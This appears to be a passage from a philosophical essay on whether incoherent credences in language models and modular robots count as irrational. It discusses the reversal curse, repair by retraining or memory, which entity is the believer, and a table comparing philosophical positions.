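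A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train a model to restore them. On facts about invented celebrities, models trained with these methods scored 86 and 45 per cent in the untrained direction, but scores fell to zero if training never required the model to restore the name it would later have to supply. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if they were separate entries. An engineer who corrected one entry might leave the other unchanged, and the model would contradict itself. The test covered only simple relations between the entries, so a more complicated link could exist.

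Failing to reverse a sentence is not always a logical error either. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Ann being a composer, for example, does not imply that any given composer is Ann.

### A robot with two planners

Some artificial systems are modular by design. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot crossing a grid to reach a goal. Its local controller looks a few steps ahead using the latest sensor readings, while its global planner works out the whole route from a map that may be out of date. A strip of slightly risky ground lies across the shortest route. The local controller treats the strip as acceptable and would send the robot up into it, but the global planner rates it as more dangerous and would send the robot right to avoid it. If control passes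 back and forth between them, the robot starts one route and then turns towards the other.

Howard calls this "belief incoherence", but the two parts might have the same estimate of the strip's danger and differ only in how much weight they give to a shorter trip. The robot has contradictory beliefs only if the two estimates differ and count as beliefs of the robot.

Howard's remedy is a rule for choosing between the recommendations, such as following the more confident part or letting one part veto the other. The rule would stop the robot from dithering, but each part would keep its own estimate of the danger, just as the agent with two credences in rain kept both when a price limit protected it from certain loss. To remove the disagreement, the engineer would have to let new sensor readings correct the planner's map, or let the planner's knowledge of past accidents correct the controller.

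### Repair by reasoning, by retraining and by a new channel

Reasoning can fail to remove incoherence because the beliefs can't be considered together, because the reasoning required is too long, or because a belief persists despite it. Incoherence between separate calls to a language model is mostly of the first kind. A call about the textile plant can't use the answer that another call gave about the newspaper, just as the agent with two stores can't consult both. This barrier is easier to overcome than that agent's, since a user can copy one answer into a conversation that contains the other.

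Length explains very little of the incoherence in these studies, because it involves only a few claims and short sums. Length would matter for larger sets of beliefs. Dragonevskiy points out that checking every group of claims up to a fixed size is manageable, but checking all of them together is NP-complete. A model could therefore pass every test on pairs of claims and still be in the mathematician's position.

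The robot is a case of the third kind. Even if its planner correctly concludes that the strip is dangerous, the controller goes on treating the strip as safe, much as each glance at a stick in water renews the belief that it is bent. A language model can be in a similar position. Suppose a user shows the model two of its answers that contradict each other, and the model works out which one is wrong and drops it. Unless someone saves the correction, the next conversation starts from the same trained model, which may give the wrong answer again.

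Retraining can make such a change last, but Hofweber and colleagues do not regard it as reasoning by the model and compare it to an outside force that changes the model's beliefs. The resulting beliefs still have to be coherent, however the model came to have them. On the remediability view, then, a model's present incoherence is not irrational merely because retraining could remove it.

Lampinen and colleagues' method is harder to classify. A model drew the inferences, and engineers then trained a model on the conclusions. If a system regularly worked out what followed from its beliefs and trained itself on the results, it would be odd to call this process an outside force. People's learning also depends on processes they don't control, such as those that gradually change how a chess player sees the board.

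An engineer can also add a new channel, such as a file in which a language agent records its conclusions, so that later conversations could use earlier corrections. But the file doesn't guarantee that the agent will use them. The agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe consult only the memories that seem important and relevant to their situation. Like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, two contradictory sentences in the file could go a long time without coming up together.

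Without such a file, it is unclear whether a correction that lasts for one conversation counts as a repair, because the remediability principle does not specify how long beliefs must stay coherent. Someone who resolves a contradiction every morning and forgets the resolution by evening has still reasoned well each morning. So a model's incoherence is inexcusable when both answers are in the conversation and the model can identify the wrong one. It becomes excusable again if the next conversation includes only one of the answers. It is a further question whether the model in that next conversation is the same believer with a poor memory or a new believer.

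### Which believer would be irrational

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several things that could have a language model's beliefs. One is the trained model, the fixed set of numbers that all its conversations use. David Chalmers rejects this candidate because the model is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. Another is the hardware, but several data centres may take turns running one conversation, and one chip may run many conversations at once.

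Beckmann and Butlin think the model as it runs in a single conversation is a stronger candidate for being the believer. Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the written transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on its own earlier internal processing. In one medium-sized model, the prediction that follows the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions. Separate conversations have no such links between them, so on this view conflicting answers in different conversations are a disagreement between two believers, and neither is incoherent.

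They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. If one persona can span many conversations, conflicting answers in different conversations could again belong to one incoherent believer.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's responses after one piece of reasoning usually predicted its other responses best when those followed the same reasoning. But these responses also predicted, with some success, the model's responses after different reasoning about the same case, so copies of a model have a good deal in common. The results therefore don't perfectly fit treating either the trained model or the single conversation as the agent.

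A system that includes a model, a memory and goals that last from day to day is a better candidate than either, at least where such a system exists. The calls to a model within a language agent serve the same plans, as do the two halves of a split-brain patient's brain. Scientist AI, a system designed by the research organisation LawZero, can calculate a probability by combining a model's answers about several possible explanations. If those answers are jointly incoherent, the system gives a worse answer, even if each call to the model is coherent by itself.

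### Two answers about a mountain

In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the largest model did especially badly on questions about which of two mountains was higher. Its typical guaranteed loss was 0.43 per ticket, the same as in the example with two credences of 0.93. Suppose that a model has beliefs, and that the trained model is the believer. In one conversation it has a credence of 0.93 in "A is higher than B", and in another it has the same credence in "It is not the case that A is higher than B". A user later shows it both answers. It could work out which to give up, but it insists on both.

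| Position | Answers in separate conversations | Both answers in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-agent requirement | Not fully rational | Not fully rational |
| Remediability view | Not irrational | Irrational once it has had time to reason |
| Within-fragment requirement | Not irrational, if each conversation uses its own fragment | Irrational |
| Jenkin's view | Slightly irrational, or not at all if nothing can pass between conversations | Much more irrational |
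| Kolodny's and Kiesewetter's views | At fault if it has evidence that does not support both credences | At fault for the same reason |
| Lee's view | No requirement of coherence applies | It does not really have both beliefs |

If each conversation has its own believer, the first column changes. There are then two believers, and each is coherent under the whole-agent requirement, though one may have misjudged the evidence. The second column stays the same, because both answers are in one conversation.

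Kolodny's and Kiesewetter's views are hard to apply because it is unclear what evidence a trained model has. It no longer has access to the text it was trained on, and Hofweber and colleagues doubt that language models of the kind they discuss have evidence in the ordinary sense. Lasonen-Aarnio's account avoids some of this difficulty. A model that answers yes however a question is phrased has a disposition that will also lead it to affirm falsehoods about rivers, dates and medicines.

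Helton's condition that people can revise whatever they really believe raises a doubt about the first column. Conversations don't change the trained model, so by that standard its stored information about the mountains is not a belief, though what it concludes within a conversation may be one. If the engineers added a memory that the system could correct and consult, its view of the mountains could become a belief by Helton's standard. On the remediability view, its incoherence would then no longer be excused once it had had time to compare the two answers.
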